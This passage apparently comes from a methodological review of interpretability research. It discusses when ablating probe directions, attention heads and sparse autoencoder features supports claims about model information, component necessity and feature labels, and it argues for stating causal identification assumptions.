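When the component is a direction, researchers often find it with a probe and then make a claim about the information the probe decodes. For example, they might remove the direction that encodes a bracket's nesting depth, see the model fail and conclude that the model needs the nesting depth stored in that layer. Jiang trained a new probe on the ablated activations to test whether the information was gone.

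In one transformer that tracked nesting depth, removing the direction that the original probe read cut the model's task accuracy by close to a third, but it did not erase the information. A new probe was 100% accurate, just like the original. Jiang explains this with a value y stored twice, as (y, y). If the original probe reads the first copy, removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads y from the second. Whether the model fails depends on which copy it uses.

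The amount of variance removed does not by itself explain the damage. Jiang compared each probe direction with random directions whose variance was within 20% of its own, and across 32 combinations of task and model, removing the random directions eliminated at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance. A probe direction can also carry too little variance for its ablation to be informative. In a pretrained Mamba model that tracked whether a string had an odd or even number of 1s (parity), the probe direction carried no more variance than a random one, so Jiang discounts the tiny effect of removing it.

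Jiang's alternative is to keep removing directions until the information is unreadable:

1. Train a probe and remove its direction from the activations.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and remove that direction as well.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance, or until reaching a limit on the number of directions.
4. Remove all these directions from the running model, and compare the damage with that from equally many random directions.

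The losses below are shares of the model's accuracy above chance.

| Task and model | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small Mamba-2 | about 66 | 97% | 0% |
| Combining permutations, small transformer | about 96 | 97% | 4% |
| Nesting depth, small transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Nesting depth, small transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |
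| Parity, Pythia-160M | 256 | 71% | 2% |

Removing a single direction had lowered the small models' performance on the parity and permutation tasks by at most 4.9%, which alone would have made the information look unimportant. The nesting-depth rows show why the comparison with random removals is essential, since removing any 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions does severe damage.

The larger test is better for claims about information, but it has weaknesses. The nesting-depth runs hit the 100-direction limit with some of the information still readable, and only 4 of 16 runs on pretrained models reached chance. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form. In one run of a small Mamba model, no linear probe could read the parity after 23 removals, yet the model still solved the task. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension may also not disturb the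 activations by the same amount, so part of the difference in effect could come from the size of the disturbance.

Jiang's subtitle says that single-direction ablation "is not a necessity test". That is right for a claim about information. But a large drop that exceeds the drop in matched controls is still evidence for the narrower claim that the model needs this direction under this ablation.

### Does the component's name fit?

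An ablation also can't show that researchers have labelled a component correctly. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this for sparse autoencoder features at two layers in each of two Pythia models. It labelled every feature with the next token that was most over-represented where the feature was active, and selected the 150 features with the strongest association in each of the four settings.

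The association alone looked convincing. It had to exceed four times the token's ordinary frequency, and none of 16 deliberately meaningless features passed. The paper then removed each selected feature on separate text and calculated

S = (rise in loss on the labelled token − rise in loss elsewhere) / standard error of this difference.

A label counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and the loss on the labelled token rose. The test supported 45% of the labels for 405 features with enough data. Matched controls, which were active about as often and as strongly but had other labels, passed on the same tokens 0.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points.

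This is strong evidence that the labels contain information, since they predict where ablation does damage far better than the features' activity alone. But the rule requires only significance and the right sign, with no minimum effect size, so we can't tell from the 45% how many features have a sizeable effect on their labelled token.

The labels that failed may still be correct. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers removed directions that should, by construction, affect the labelled token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions. In the larger model, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so the check could not validate the test there. A second test, which switched features on where they were normally inactive, supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

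### Stating the assumptions

Every check so far tests an assumption that links an ablation effect to a broader claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to list these assumptions in a numbered section. They also ask authors to state in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, test or otherwise challenge each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

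Lin and Liu found no section on assumptions in any of the 10 papers they first audited. In a later audit of 30 papers, two coders again found none. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 treated a measure such as an ablation effect as if it established the causal claim, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders read only abstracts and basic descriptions, where a section on assumptions would rarely appear, so finding none in the 30 papers is weaker evidence than it looks. The coders' agreement was also modest, and Lin and Liu advise against treating the 19 to 26 as a precise estimate.

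The proposal to list assumptions is sensible even if the audit is limited. For the 144-head example, the assumptions would include that the code changes only the named head, that the replacement value does no damage itself, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu acknowledge the objection that such sections will turn into boilerplate. A list is useful mainly if each assumption comes with a test that it could fail.

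### What each check allows the team to claim

In the table, each claim about the head requires the checks in the rows above it as well.

| Check passed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| tests of the ablation code, and the corrected test against zero | Removing the head has an effect: it lowers the average margin. |
| minimum-effect test | Removing the head lowers the average margin by more than 0.3 logits. |
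| size-matched controls, with the minimum applied to the difference | Removing the head does over 0.3 logits more damage than the average equally large disturbance in the same layer. |
| control task, with the minimum applied to the difference | The extra damage is mainly to picking the right name, compared with the control task. |
| the same results under a second ablation method | The conclusion does not depend on one replacement value. |

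A head that passes all these tests is specifically needed for picking the right name under these two ablations, as measured by the logit difference on prompts of this kind. Whether such a result carries over to other settings is a separate question for Joshi and colleagues. Claims about information also need a test like Jiang's, and a label such as "name mover" needs evidence about what the head does. Another set of components may meet the same standard, as Yavuz found with neurons, and other reasonable analyses may disagree, as Mahale found with circuits. Huang claims only that the five GPT-2 heads have a replicated effect beyond matched controls, not that they carry out the copying.
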